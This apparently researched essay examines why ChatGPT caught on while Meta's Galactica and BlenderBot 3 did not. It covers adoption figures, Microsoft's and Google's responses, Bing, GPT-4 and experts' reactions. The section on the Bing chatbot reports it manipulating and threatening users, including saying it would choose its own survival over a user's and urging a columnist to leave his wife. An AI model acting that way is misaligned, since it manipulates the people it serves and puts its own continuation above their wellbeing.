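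On some measures Galactica was more capable than what OpenAI was selling. When Taylor and colleagues tested models on equations in LaTeX, the notation scientists use to typeset formulas, Galactica scored 68.2% and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 49.0%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions testing truthfulness, Galactica scored only 26%, compared with 21% for OPT-175B. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that 26% was low and wrote that production use would require some way to verify the model's output.

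Scientists were posting wrong and biased outputs from Galactica within hours, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, two researchers described asking it about their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but got details wrong, such as mixing up related algorithms. They argued that an explanation is useless if only an expert can check it. Galactica also wrote a research paper on the history of bears in space when another user asked for one.

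ChatGPT also stated false things confidently (VentureBeat, 2023), but it spread anyway. LeCun claimed that Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT, and Pineau said that it made things up less than other models did. Neither gave a measurement. If they were right, accuracy alone can't explain why Galactica lasted three days while ChatGPT became a sensation.

A better explanation is that people expected different things from ChatGPT and Galactica. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers. Meta advertised Galactica as able to summarise academic literature and solve maths problems, and an invented citation defeats the purpose of such a tool. A similar mistake in a joke or a draft email matters much less. Galactica's first users were also unusually good at spotting errors. Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had meant it as a low-key research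 release, but that people "had a product expectation" and that the gap between this expectation and the research was too big.

Pineau said Meta took down the Galactica demo so that it would not mislead people. But according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*, LeCun said the research team alone made the decision, to protect its members' mental health, and he blamed "anti-Meta prejudice" for the backlash. Either way, Galactica is weak evidence about what the public wanted, because specialists' criticism ended the demo before many other people could have tried it.

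### LeCun's argument that ChatGPT was nothing new

In January 2023 Cade Metz of the *New York Times* asked LeCun whether the public would ever associate Meta's AI lab with breakthroughs as it did OpenAI. "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative", LeCun replied, according to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He said that Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, that its DeepMind unit had pioneered RLHF, and that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar technology. He compared ChatGPT to Watson, the IBM computer that played *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a case of good engineering rather than new science. Google and Meta had no such product, he said, because both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up".

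LeCun was largely right about the techniques, and AI researchers generally agreed with him, according to *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (Carpenter, 2023). But other firms didn't necessarily have something equally useful, because further training can change how well a model performs, as Meta's own experiments show. In the task test described above, OPT-175B gave good replies 43.0% of the time when researchers prompted it with a few examples. After further training on dialogue, it became BlenderBot 3 and reached 64.8% with the same architecture and number of parameters.

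Xu and colleagues later retrained BlenderBot 3 on its users' conversations and feedback. In a different test, the share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. That difference adds up over a conversation. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through 12 replies without a bad one is about 15% for the old version (0.853¹²) and 50% for the new one (0.944¹²). Real errors probably cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two chatbots built with nearly identical techniques could give users very different experiences. Carpenter similarly attributes ChatGPT's success partly to "a certain threshold of reliability".

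In a tweet that Digital Trends reproduced, LeCun also wrote that RLHF "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes". This limitation is serious for a search engine or a medical tool. But the most frequent mistakes are the ones most users run into, so reducing them could be enough to make a chatbot popular.

He also attributed ChatGPT's advantage over Galactica to the two months OpenAI had spent collecting feedback from millions of users and paying people to label it. That may be why ChatGPT was better by late January, but it can't explain why the first million users signed up within five days.

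The claim about having a lot to lose fits Google better than Meta. Xu and colleagues note that Google published a paper in 2022 on LaMDA, a conversational model with 137 billion parameters, but did not release the model. Meta opened two demos to the public in just over three months, but became more careful after Galactica. When it released its Llama models in February 2023, it required researchers to fill out a form to get access, and LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta the last time. Fear of embarrassment can explain why Meta had no rival to ChatGPT in January 2023, but not why the public had shown so little interest in BlenderBot 3 the previous summer.

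### What else differed from ChatGPT

| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT-175B | 120 billion parameters, trained mostly on scientific papers |
| Training to be useful | Further training on dialogue tasks | Example prompts mixed into the original training |
| Sensitive questions | Changed the subject | Blocked some political queries |
| Availability | United States only | Online for three days |
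| Presented as | A research demo for conversation | A tool for scientific knowledge |
| Maker | Meta | Meta |

The country limit is the easiest of these to discount for BlenderBot 3. It was in place from the first day, and Americans had access throughout, so it can't explain why their use collapsed. It did keep out most of the world, including Meyer, who complained about it from Germany.

The effect of Meta's reputation is harder to assess. LeCun thought people judged Galactica more harshly because it came from Meta, and OpenAI had no social network with a record of misinformation scandals. However, Meyer called Meta's defence of BlenderBot 3 "fair enough", and people complained mostly about specific bad outputs from both systems. Measuring the effect of reputation would require showing people the same chatbot under two company names.

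Model quality and tuning are the most important differences between ChatGPT and these chatbots, and these cases can't separate their effects. OpenAI used a different model and trained it differently to be helpful, and BlenderBot 3 also had a filter that derailed conversations, so comparing ChatGPT with a free chatbot on a weaker model doesn't isolate capability as intended. A cleaner test would have put GPT-3.5 on BlenderBot 3's page with the same filter, or given OPT-175B the training that OpenAI gave ChatGPT. Without such a test, BlenderBot 3's failure supports capability as the missing component only if better tuning counts as capability. Under the definitions used here, most of that tuning counts as interface, so BlenderBot 3 may have failed partly because its interface was worse, even though it also had a chat window.

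## ChatGPT's first ten weeks

OpenAI's staff expected only a modest response when the company released ChatGPT. The ten weeks before the new Bing, from 30 November 2022 to 6 February 2023, are the best evidence of the launch's own effect.

### Why OpenAI released it

The New York Times reported that in mid-November OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot in about two weeks, using GPT-3.5 rather than the unreleased GPT-4. Some executives feared that a rival would release one first. They also hoped for feedback that would help them improve GPT-4. This fits OpenAI's public explanation in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), which says the company released ChatGPT as a research preview to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses.

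Work on ChatGPT began months before the final two weeks. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traces the chatbot to early 2022, when a team at OpenAI thought that conversations would supply the constant human feedback it needed for training. Evan Morikawa, who managed the engineers, told Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI* that the product work began that summer.

Brockman told Kahn that beta testers did not take to the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped, because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build tools for particular fields, but that failed too, partly because it lacked the right data, and it released the general chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary".

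The testers had a chat window and a capable model, and presumably paid nothing, yet they reacted very differently from the public in December. They may have been too few or too used to language models to be a fair sample, and the model may have improved before the launch. They also had no crowd of other users whose examples would have shown them what to ask.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (quoted in Willison, 2023) that many OpenAI employees did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the company announced a million users within five days. Altman said in January that he would have expected about "one order of magnitude less of everything", which is close to the highest bet.

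Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, take nearly the opposite view, calling the launch a "carefully staged" media event. They argue from theories of how media events work and offer no evidence about OpenAI's plans. The insiders' account could be biased too, since a surprise hit makes a better story than a campaign. Kahn notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time, which the company calls a coincidence. But OpenAI had not prepared enough computers to serve a mass audience, as it probably would have if it had planned for one.

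### What the adoption figures count

OpenAI's own figure of a million users in five days presumably counts sign-ups, including people who tried ChatGPT once and left.

The better-known figure of 100 million was an estimate by the bank UBS, based on Similarweb's estimates of website traffic. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported it as the number of monthly active users ChatGPT had reached in January. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reported that the bank's research note gave 123 million unique visitors a month, 116% more than a month earlier. That implies 57 million visitors in the first month (123 / 2.16). Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* gave the same number for "monthly active users", so UBS was treating visitors to the website as users.

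Similarweb has to extrapolate from third-party data, and its estimates may include people who gave up after seeing a notice that the service was full. It may also have counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop.

A visitor can also make several visits. Carr, in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, puts the peak on 31 January at 28 million visits from 15.7 million visitors. A claim in Wodecki's article that ChatGPT had 266 million total users probably comes from confusing visits with visitors. ChatGPT had 57 million visitors in December and 123 million in January, which would total only 180 million even if nobody had visited in both months.

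Most people used ChatGPT lightly. UBS put the January average at 13 million visitors a day. Spread over 31 days and 123 million people, that means each person visited on a little over three days, on average.

Other estimates were much lower. Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023) put the number of users at "5 million-plus" in January. The New York Times reported in early February that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the figures.

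| Figure | Who produced it | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million in five days | OpenAI | Accounts |
| Over 5 million, January | Forbes, own estimate | Users, undefined |
| Over 30 million, early February | Unnamed press sources | Users, undefined |
| About 5 million a day, early February | Unnamed press sources | Visits |
| 57 million, first month | UBS, from web traffic | Visitors within a month |
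| 100 to 123 million, January | UBS, from web traffic | Visitors within a month |
| About 25 million a day, late January | Similarweb | Visits |

The two figures for daily visits differ by a factor of five. The press sources may have had old numbers, but that can't easily explain the whole gap. Similarweb estimated that traffic was growing by 3.4% a day, which doubles it every three weeks, so the numbers would have had to be about seven weeks old to explain all of it. OpenAI may also have counted only people who got into the chat, or Similarweb's estimates may have been too high. Anywhere from 30 million to over 100 million people could plausibly have used ChatGPT in January.

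OpenAI's later statements don't settle this. In November 2023, Altman announced 100 million weekly users, which is a stricter measure than monthly visitors.

The claim that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history depends on the UBS figure. It also relies on comparing visitors to a web page with monthly users of TikTok, which took nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. Opening a web page is easier than installing an app and finding friends on it. OpenAI's own figure for the first five days is enough to support the claim that ChatGPT grew far faster than its makers expected.

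### How it spread

Someone who heard about ChatGPT in December could be using it minutes later. Altman's launch tweet linked to a page where anyone could sign up for free. A waitlist would have interrupted ChatGPT's spread, because many people would have lost interest by the time they got in.

New users then got an answer within seconds, on a subject they had chosen. In the first 24 hours, according to Kahn, a software engineer had ChatGPT debug his code, a food blogger asked for a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, a dermatologist asked medical questions, and students did their homework. Each could judge the answer in a field they knew. This step depended on capability. Galactica's users had also tested it on their own subjects, but they mostly shared its mistakes.

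Next, people posted the results. A screenshot of a chat shows both the question and the answer, so anyone who sees it can try the same prompt or a variation. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) used the colours of the chat window to find ChatGPT screenshots in tweets posted up to late March 2023, and extracted 93,623 prompts from them. When they grouped the prompts by topic, the biggest groups were questions about Covid vaccines (650), requests for rap lyrics (637) and translations (583), followed by role-playing games and rhymed poems. Each group made up less than 1% of the total, so people were showing each other very different uses. These posts gave newcomers thousands of ideas for what to talk about, which the beta testers had lacked.

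The growth then became news. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users between the launch and 1 February. Tweets surged at first, declined from mid-December until the new year, and rose again in January after news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version. Only about 20% of these users began tweeting about ChatGPT in the first 12 days, which made up 19% of the period, so the discussion kept attracting new people well after the launch.

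Traffic data support this account but don't prove it. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* (2023) reports that visits to OpenAI's website rose from 18 million in November to 304 million in December and 667 million in January. In the last two months, just under 30% of visits came from search engines, and most of those landed on the post announcing ChatGPT (65% in December and 73% in January). Regular users had little reason to open that post, so most of these visitors were probably newcomers looking up a name they had heard. Wodecki adds that display advertising was the least-used source of traffic.

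These figures can't show whether newcomers heard of ChatGPT from friends or from the press. Almost two-thirds of desktop visits in January were "direct", a category that usually includes both regular users and people who click a link in a private message. The end of the holidays may also explain part of the rise in January, as students and office workers went back to writing. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) found that education was the leading topic that month, whereas search engines had led in December.

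### The chat window or the price?

OpenAI launched the chat interface and free access together and never fully separated them during these ten weeks. The capacity limits and the paid subscription are the closest thing to a test of their separate effects.

OpenAI did not have enough computers for everyone who wanted to use ChatGPT. Forbes reported that full servers were turning users away, that the service had recently gone down for two hours, and that OpenAI had moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training. Many free users had to wait or left without using it, but traffic kept growing. A moderate charge might still have slowed the spread, because paying would have meant entering card details and deciding in advance that the product was worth it, while users who met a delay could try again later.

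On 1 February OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus, which for $20 a month offered access at peak times, faster answers and new features first. Even an exact count of subscribers would be weak evidence of how many people would have tried ChatGPT in December if they had had to pay $20 first, because free access to the same chat window continued and subscribers were paying for reliability. OpenAI also planned to begin by inviting Americans from a waitlist over the following weeks, according to TheWrap's *ChatGPT Sets $20 Monthly Fee for Premium Service*, and the new Bing came out six days after the announcement.

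Free access was expensive for OpenAI. If each of 13 million daily visitors had one chat that cost 2 cents, the low end of Altman's "single-digit cents", OpenAI would have paid $260,000 a day, or about $8 million a month. Documents that Kahn saw projected less than $30 million in revenue for all of 2022. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was looking for ways to cover these costs. A company that had to break even would have charged users or limited use from the start, and ChatGPT would have spread less through sharing.

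Comparing ChatGPT with the Playground, where an answer cost about a cent, doesn't isolate the effect of free access either. People who switched to ChatGPT got a simpler window and a model better trained for dialogue as well as a lower price. There is no direct evidence of how many of the first million users would have paid for the chat window, or would have used a free Playground. OpenAI could have tested the effect of price by showing one to a random share of visitors, although free users' screenshots would still have influenced the visitors who saw a price.

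### Who paid attention

Miyazaki and colleagues counted how many people used the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence each week in a 10% sample of English tweets. The number was steady until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly. Because they counted users rather than tweets, a few very active accounts can't explain the increase. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide. Searches for ChatGPT spiked in the United States in early December but climbed more steadily worldwide, according to Synthedia.

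The same team counted English tweets about individual AI tools up to 26 March 2023, after removing retweets and likely bots. Dividing each count by the days since that tool's release gives a rough comparison between tools.

| Tool | Release date used | Tweets | Tweets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | About 230 |
| Midjourney (images) | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | About 950 |
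| Stable Diffusion (images) | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | About 1,070 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | About 15,000 |

ChatGPT's count includes the weeks after Bing and GPT-4, which probably inflated it. GPT-3's count includes people who mentioned GPT-3 only because of ChatGPT. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of more than sixty to one.

Image generators also gave people something easy to share, but attracted far less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that text matters in more occupations than images do, and that readers find it harder to tell AI text from human writing. They also credit the partnership with Microsoft. That could help explain the discussion in January, but the surge in early December came before news of the investment.

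Part of the new attention to AI was opportunism. Miyazaki and colleagues found that cryptocurrency grew more sharply than any other topic in AI tweets after the launch. Before the launch, the words most typical of AI tweets, apart from the names of AI tools, were "data" and "technology". Afterwards they included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. Some people posting about AI were probably using a popular hashtag to promote something else, so the rise in AI tweets overstates the rise in interest in AI. Twitter and search data also can't show whether newspapers started the conversation or followed it.

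Programmers were among the first to join the Twitter conversation about ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues used a language model to infer users' occupations from their profiles, then used an American database to find the skills each occupation requires. Each additional unit of programming skill was associated with a roughly 10% higher rate of joining the conversation at any given time, and each additional unit of writing skill with a rate about 3% lower. Some writers joined to object. On 10 December, a widely shared tweet described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and authors, editors and artists responded angrily. Their criticism will also have made more people aware of ChatGPT.

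The conversation became less favourable over these two months, mainly because more sceptical people joined it. Early users did not generally change their minds. A fall in average sentiment on social media can therefore be a sign that a product is reaching a wider public.

The studies differ on which occupations tweeted most. Computer programmers lead in Rauchfleisch and colleagues' data, with 14.3% of the tweets whose authors they could classify. Koonchanok and colleagues, who followed the hashtag #ChatGPT until June 2023, put arts and entertainment at 13.4% and computing and mathematics at 8.8%. The two teams grouped occupations differently and covered different periods, so the exact ranking means little. Miyazaki and colleagues corrected for how common each occupation is on Twitter. Of the 30 occupations they examined, only streamers posted about generative AI less than expected, while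 lawyers, teachers and salespeople posted more. Their comparison covers image generators and older models as well as ChatGPT.

ChatGPT spread virally among people in many occupations, well beyond the technology industry, but its early users were mostly men. Economists who analysed users' first names found that roughly 80% of weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

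### How Microsoft and Google responded

In January Microsoft announced that it was expanding its partnership with OpenAI, with up to $10 billion in new investment. Kahn reports that Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and had already invested $3 billion. It was also selling products built on OpenAI's models and knew what they could do. OpenAI had been raising money when it launched ChatGPT, so a deal of some kind may well have followed without ChatGPT's success. The timing suggests that Microsoft was responding to that success, which could have raised the price or sped up the negotiations, but Kahn's account doesn't establish either. ChatGPT had a clearer effect on other investors, who tried to buy more shares from OpenAI's employees and founders than were for sale. Unlike Microsoft, most of them had not spent years working with the models.

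Google is a better test of whether rivals responded to the technology or its adoption, because it already had LaMDA and had held it back for fear that misuse would damage its reputation. Yet its executives reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release. According to New York Times reporting that Kahn summarises, chief executive Sundar Pichai held meetings to redefine the company's AI strategy. Google planned to release 20 AI products and demonstrate a search engine with a chat interface within the year, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

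Google's executives learned from ChatGPT mainly that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, so releasing one now looked less risky for the company's reputation. Waiting also looked like a bigger commercial risk, because search brought in about 60% of Google's revenue and people were already discussing whether ChatGPT would replace it.

Adoption was therefore probably the main trigger, since a chatbot that could answer questions but had only 50,000 users would probably not have caused a code red at Google. But adoption mattered because of what ChatGPT could do. A free game with as many users would not have threatened Google's search business. On 6 February 2023, Google announced that it would soon release a chatbot called Bard.

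## The Bing chatbot and GPT-4

Microsoft launched its chatbot the day after Google announced Bard, and OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks later. Both products had a more capable model than ChatGPT, and both companies initially restricted access. ChatGPT was still growing quickly, so neither release had a quiet period before it to compare it with. But the releases can help show which parts of the reaction depended on capability alone, because most people could only read about the new model.

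### Bing's launch behind a waitlist

Microsoft (2023) said on 7 February that the new Bing ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. The chatbot could search the web and link to its sources. Anyone could try a few sample queries, but people had to join a waitlist to ask their own questions.

Microsoft did not name the model. Many observers assumed it was GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed this the day GPT-4 launched, GeekWire reported. Some people had therefore had access to GPT-4 for 35 days before its official release.

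After about a month, Bing's preview had more than a million users and had hosted around 45 million chats, or roughly 1.5 million a day, according to 9to5Google (2023). Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT had 153 million visitors in February, so Bing's audience was about a hundredth as large, despite its better model. The waitlist probably explains much of this difference, though ChatGPT also had a ten-week head start.

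### The hostile conversations

Within days, testers were posting conversations in which Bing was hostile or manipulative. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and told him that he had not been a good user. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

On 16 February, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an account of the most famous conversation, in which Bing called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. GeekWire reported that the exchange unsettled him so much he had trouble sleeping.

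Microsoft had published an explanation the night before in *The new Bing & Edge*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into answers that did not fit its intended tone. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model also tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft added that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use it had not fully foreseen.

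On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, as Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* reported. According to Microsoft data quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*, the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A very small share of use had therefore produced most of the bad publicity. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and let users choose a precise, balanced or creative tone.

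The Bing chatbot became a worldwide story with only a million testers. Fortune (2023) called it one of the first introductions to generative AI for many consumers, "and certainly highest-profile". Most of those consumers must have encountered it through the news. A chatbot can evidently attract public attention without free access if a few people with large audiences can use it and have something strange to report.

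The extra attention the incidents brought is harder to measure. Traffic to Bing's website surged between February and March, then fell nearly to its earlier level by June, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT saw its first-ever user decline in June*. The launch and Roose's article were nine days apart, so monthly figures can't separate people who came for a better search engine from people who wanted to talk to Sydney. Search counts for "Bing" would have the same problem, because both groups would type the same word.

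The incidents also don't show how much of the reaction was due to capability alone. Bing's strange behaviour arrived together with its stronger model, which could probably write more convincing threats and declarations of love. But GPT-4 caused no comparable scandal when OpenAI put it into ChatGPT in March. OpenAI had spent six months training GPT-4 to behave well, while Microsoft had released an early version with its own modifications. This suggests that Bing's behaviour came mainly from how Microsoft had tuned and deployed the model. The length of conversations also mattered, so the chat interface was part of the cause.

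### How much better GPT-4 was

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The best-known result in the launch post, *GPT-4*, came from a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

The first of those figures was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. GPT-4 reached the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys, but only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys on the written parts. It was still far better than GPT-3.5, but the headline figure exaggerated how close it was to an excellent lawyer.

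OpenAI also reported in its post that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on its internal tests of factual accuracy. The company translated a set of 14,000 multiple-choice questions into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 did in English.

These gains fit the narrow definition of capability better than ChatGPT's did. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from its original training on text, and that RLHF did not improve exam results and could lower them. But RLHF did help GPT-4 resist common misconceptions. It was only slightly better at this than GPT-3.5 before RLHF, and much better afterward. The same training therefore improved truthfulness more when OpenAI applied it to a better model.

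Many users would have had trouble noticing GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. OpenAI acknowledged that in casual conversation the difference "can be subtle" and became clear only when a task was complex enough. Someone who used ChatGPT to write rhymed poems had much less reason to want GPT-4 than a programmer did.

### Who could use GPT-4

OpenAI offered GPT-4, with a usage cap, to people who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Free users kept GPT-3.5. Developers had to join a waitlist for API access. They then paid 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output, 15 to 30 times the price of the ChatGPT model in the API. Fortune (2023) reported that the payment company Stripe, the education non-profit Khan Academy and the language app Duolingo were also building GPT-4 into their products.

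OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained", so the price of GPT-4 access was partly a way to ration computing capacity. The company hoped to offer some free GPT-4 queries later.

This arrangement is close to a test of capability without free access. The model improved a lot, while the company and the chat window stayed the same. If capability alone drives adoption, more people should have come to ChatGPT after 14 March than the existing trend would predict.

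### ChatGPT's traffic after the launch

Similarweb's *ChatGPT's Growth Begins to Flatten, up 12.6% from March to April* gives monthly growth rates from January to April. Similarweb's *As ChatGPT Growth Flattened in May, Google Bard Rose 187%* and *ChatGPT Drops About 10% in Traffic as the Novelty Wears Off* (2023) continue the series to June. Months differ in length, so the table also converts the figures to visits per day.

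| Month | Visits | Change in visits | Visits per day | Change in visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 266 million | | 8.6 million | |
| January 2023 | 616 million | +132% | 19.9 million | +132% |
| February | 1.00 billion | +63% | 35.8 million | +80% |
| March | 1.56 billion | +56% | 50.3 million | +41% |
| April | 1.76 billion | +13% | 58.5 million | +16% |
| May | About 1.8 billion | About 2% | About 58 million | About −1% |
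| June | About 1.6 billion | −10% | About 54 million | −7% |

Growth in daily traffic slowed steadily from January onwards, with no sign of a jump after GPT-4. In absolute terms, the increase in daily visits was also largest in February, at 15.9 million, compared with 14.6 million in March and 8.2 million in April. The monthly totals make growth appear to hold up in March and then collapse, mostly because February has only 28 days.

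Visitor numbers show no acceleration either. They rose by about 24% from January to February, if UBS's January figure is comparable, and then by about 16% a month, or 35% over two months, to 206.7 million in April.

GPT-4 may still have increased traffic, because growth could have slowed even more without it. ChatGPT was already one of the world's most visited websites and could not keep doubling. Similarweb suggests that some people were using GPT-4 through other companies' products. Website figures also leave out use of ChatGPT's iPhone app, which was available from May. The end of the school year probably explains part of the fall in June.

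Visits are also a poor measure of demand for GPT-4. A free user who starts paying $20 a month may not visit any more often, so subscriptions could have grown quickly without raising the visit counts in the table. The traffic figures therefore support only the conclusion that a large gain in capability behind a paywall did not visibly bring new people to ChatGPT.

Bing offered GPT-4 at no charge, which complicates the explanation that only free access was missing. Fortune was already describing Microsoft as opening the chatbot to everyone in mid-March, and Microsoft (2023) formally ended the waitlist on 4 May. By then Bing had a chat window, free access and a stronger model than free ChatGPT, but worldwide visits to its website had fallen by 9.7% in April and kept falling in May.

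Bing's total traffic consists mostly of ordinary searches, so growth in chat might not show up in it. Microsoft also limited conversations and tied the chatbot to its own browser, Edge. But the timing probably mattered most, because the same three components can have a much smaller effect the second time. ChatGPT had already given people their first useful chatbot, so Bing offered most of them a somewhat better version of something they already had.

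Traffic to ChatGPT did not clearly pass its May 2023 peak until a year later. Similarweb's *ChatGPT on Track for 2 Billion Visits in May* (2024) attributes the growth to new features and wider free access, which again arrived together.

### What changed on Weibo

Chinese social media shows how people reacted to GPT-4 when few of them could use it. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, although some found ways around this. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023) collected 145,219 posts about ChatGPT from the microblogging site Weibo. The study used a language model to label each post positive, neutral or negative, and compared posts from before GPT-4's release with posts from the seven weeks after it.

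| Topic | Positive before | Positive after | Negative before | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education in general | 2.3% | 4.4% | 15% | 12.2% |
| Exams and cheating | 2.1% | 5.9% | 41.9% | 23.7% |
| Homework | 4.7% | 17.9% | Little change | Little change |

Posts about artificial intelligence in general became less neutral after GPT-4. Before it, 18.4% of them were negative and 7.6% positive. Sentiment about law, morals and ethics did not change significantly, and just over 1% of those posts were positive in both periods.

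Tian and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to GPT-4's abilities. Their design can't establish that, because the earlier period covers 15 weeks and sentiment may already have been improving before March. Baidu also released Ernie Bot, the leading Chinese alternative, on 16 March. This was what Muñoz and colleagues call a simultaneous event, and it probably mattered more to many Weibo users than an American product they couldn't officially buy.

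The topics people discussed also changed. Posts that mentioned cheating fell from about 15 a day to fewer than 3, and those that mentioned homework fell from 47 a day to 29, while posts that mentioned law more than doubled. If the most worried teachers and parents stopped posting about exams, average sentiment on that topic would improve without anyone changing their mind. Tian and colleagues suggest that schools' measures against cheating may have calmed some people.

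They also estimate that GPT-4 directly attracted about 20,000 users to the discussion, since only 5,780 people posted in both periods. But any popular topic attracts new people over time. Posts per day rose by about 25%, or 17% without two search terms that the team used only for the later period. That is a modest increase given how much GPT-4 improved on exams, and some of it must have come from Ernie Bot and other news.

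### Which systems changed experts' minds

Experts could learn what GPT-4 could do before its public release. In *The Age of AI has begun* (2023), Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, recalled challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam, which he expected to take two or three years. In September 2022, he watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and he came to regard it as the most important advance since the graphical user interface. Gates is not an AI researcher and had a stake in Microsoft's success, but by his account the demonstration took place two months before ChatGPT's release.

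Microsoft researchers also had early access to GPT-4. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) tested an early version on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that people could reasonably see it as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version, so they had to take some of the findings on trust.

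Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind attracted the most attention. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

In an interview with Heaven for *MIT Technology Review*, Hinton pointed to the new generation of language models, and GPT-4 in particular. He compared them with the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. The largest models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person, so he concluded that these models might have a better way of learning than the brain does. Many copies of the same model can also train on different data and combine what they learn.

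Google's PaLM model also mattered to Hinton. He told Will Knight, for the *Wired* article *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer* (2023), that he had made up a joke and asked PaLM to explain it. PaLM explained it clearly, which he had not expected a model to be able to do for a long time. He could try PaLM because he worked at Google, so his experience did not depend directly on viral adoption or a free public chatbot.

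Hinton's case still doesn't show that experts react immediately to a new capability. Google's researchers published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, about a year before he went public. Reading about the ability apparently affected him less than testing it himself with a joke the model could not have seen.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gave more weight to conversation. His *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023) argued that people could now mistake AI systems for human beings. He wrote that a year earlier he probably would not have signed a letter calling for a pause, but that progress had accelerated unexpectedly. In later talks, he traced his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT's release. Capability and interface are hard to separate in his account, because passing for human in a chat depends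 on both.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long doubted that computers would soon rival human thought, could not trace his reaction to a single release. In a 2023 podcast interview, he described a progression from chess and Go programs to machine translation, and then to systems that answered hard questions and wrote poetry. LeCun saw the same models and still held that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

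These accounts come from a few famous people, who may have simplified their own histories afterwards. Hinton and Gates changed their minds because a model did something they had expected to take much longer. Forum users who knew the API models, by contrast, mostly kept their forecasts after ChatGPT. Someone who had already tried GPT-3.5 was less likely to be surprised in this way by ChatGPT than by GPT-4.

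### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter that Bengio signed. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, also signed, as did tens of thousands of people later.

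The signatories gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", for which they cited OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and the study by Bubeck and colleagues. The second was an "out-of-control race" between laboratories to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control.

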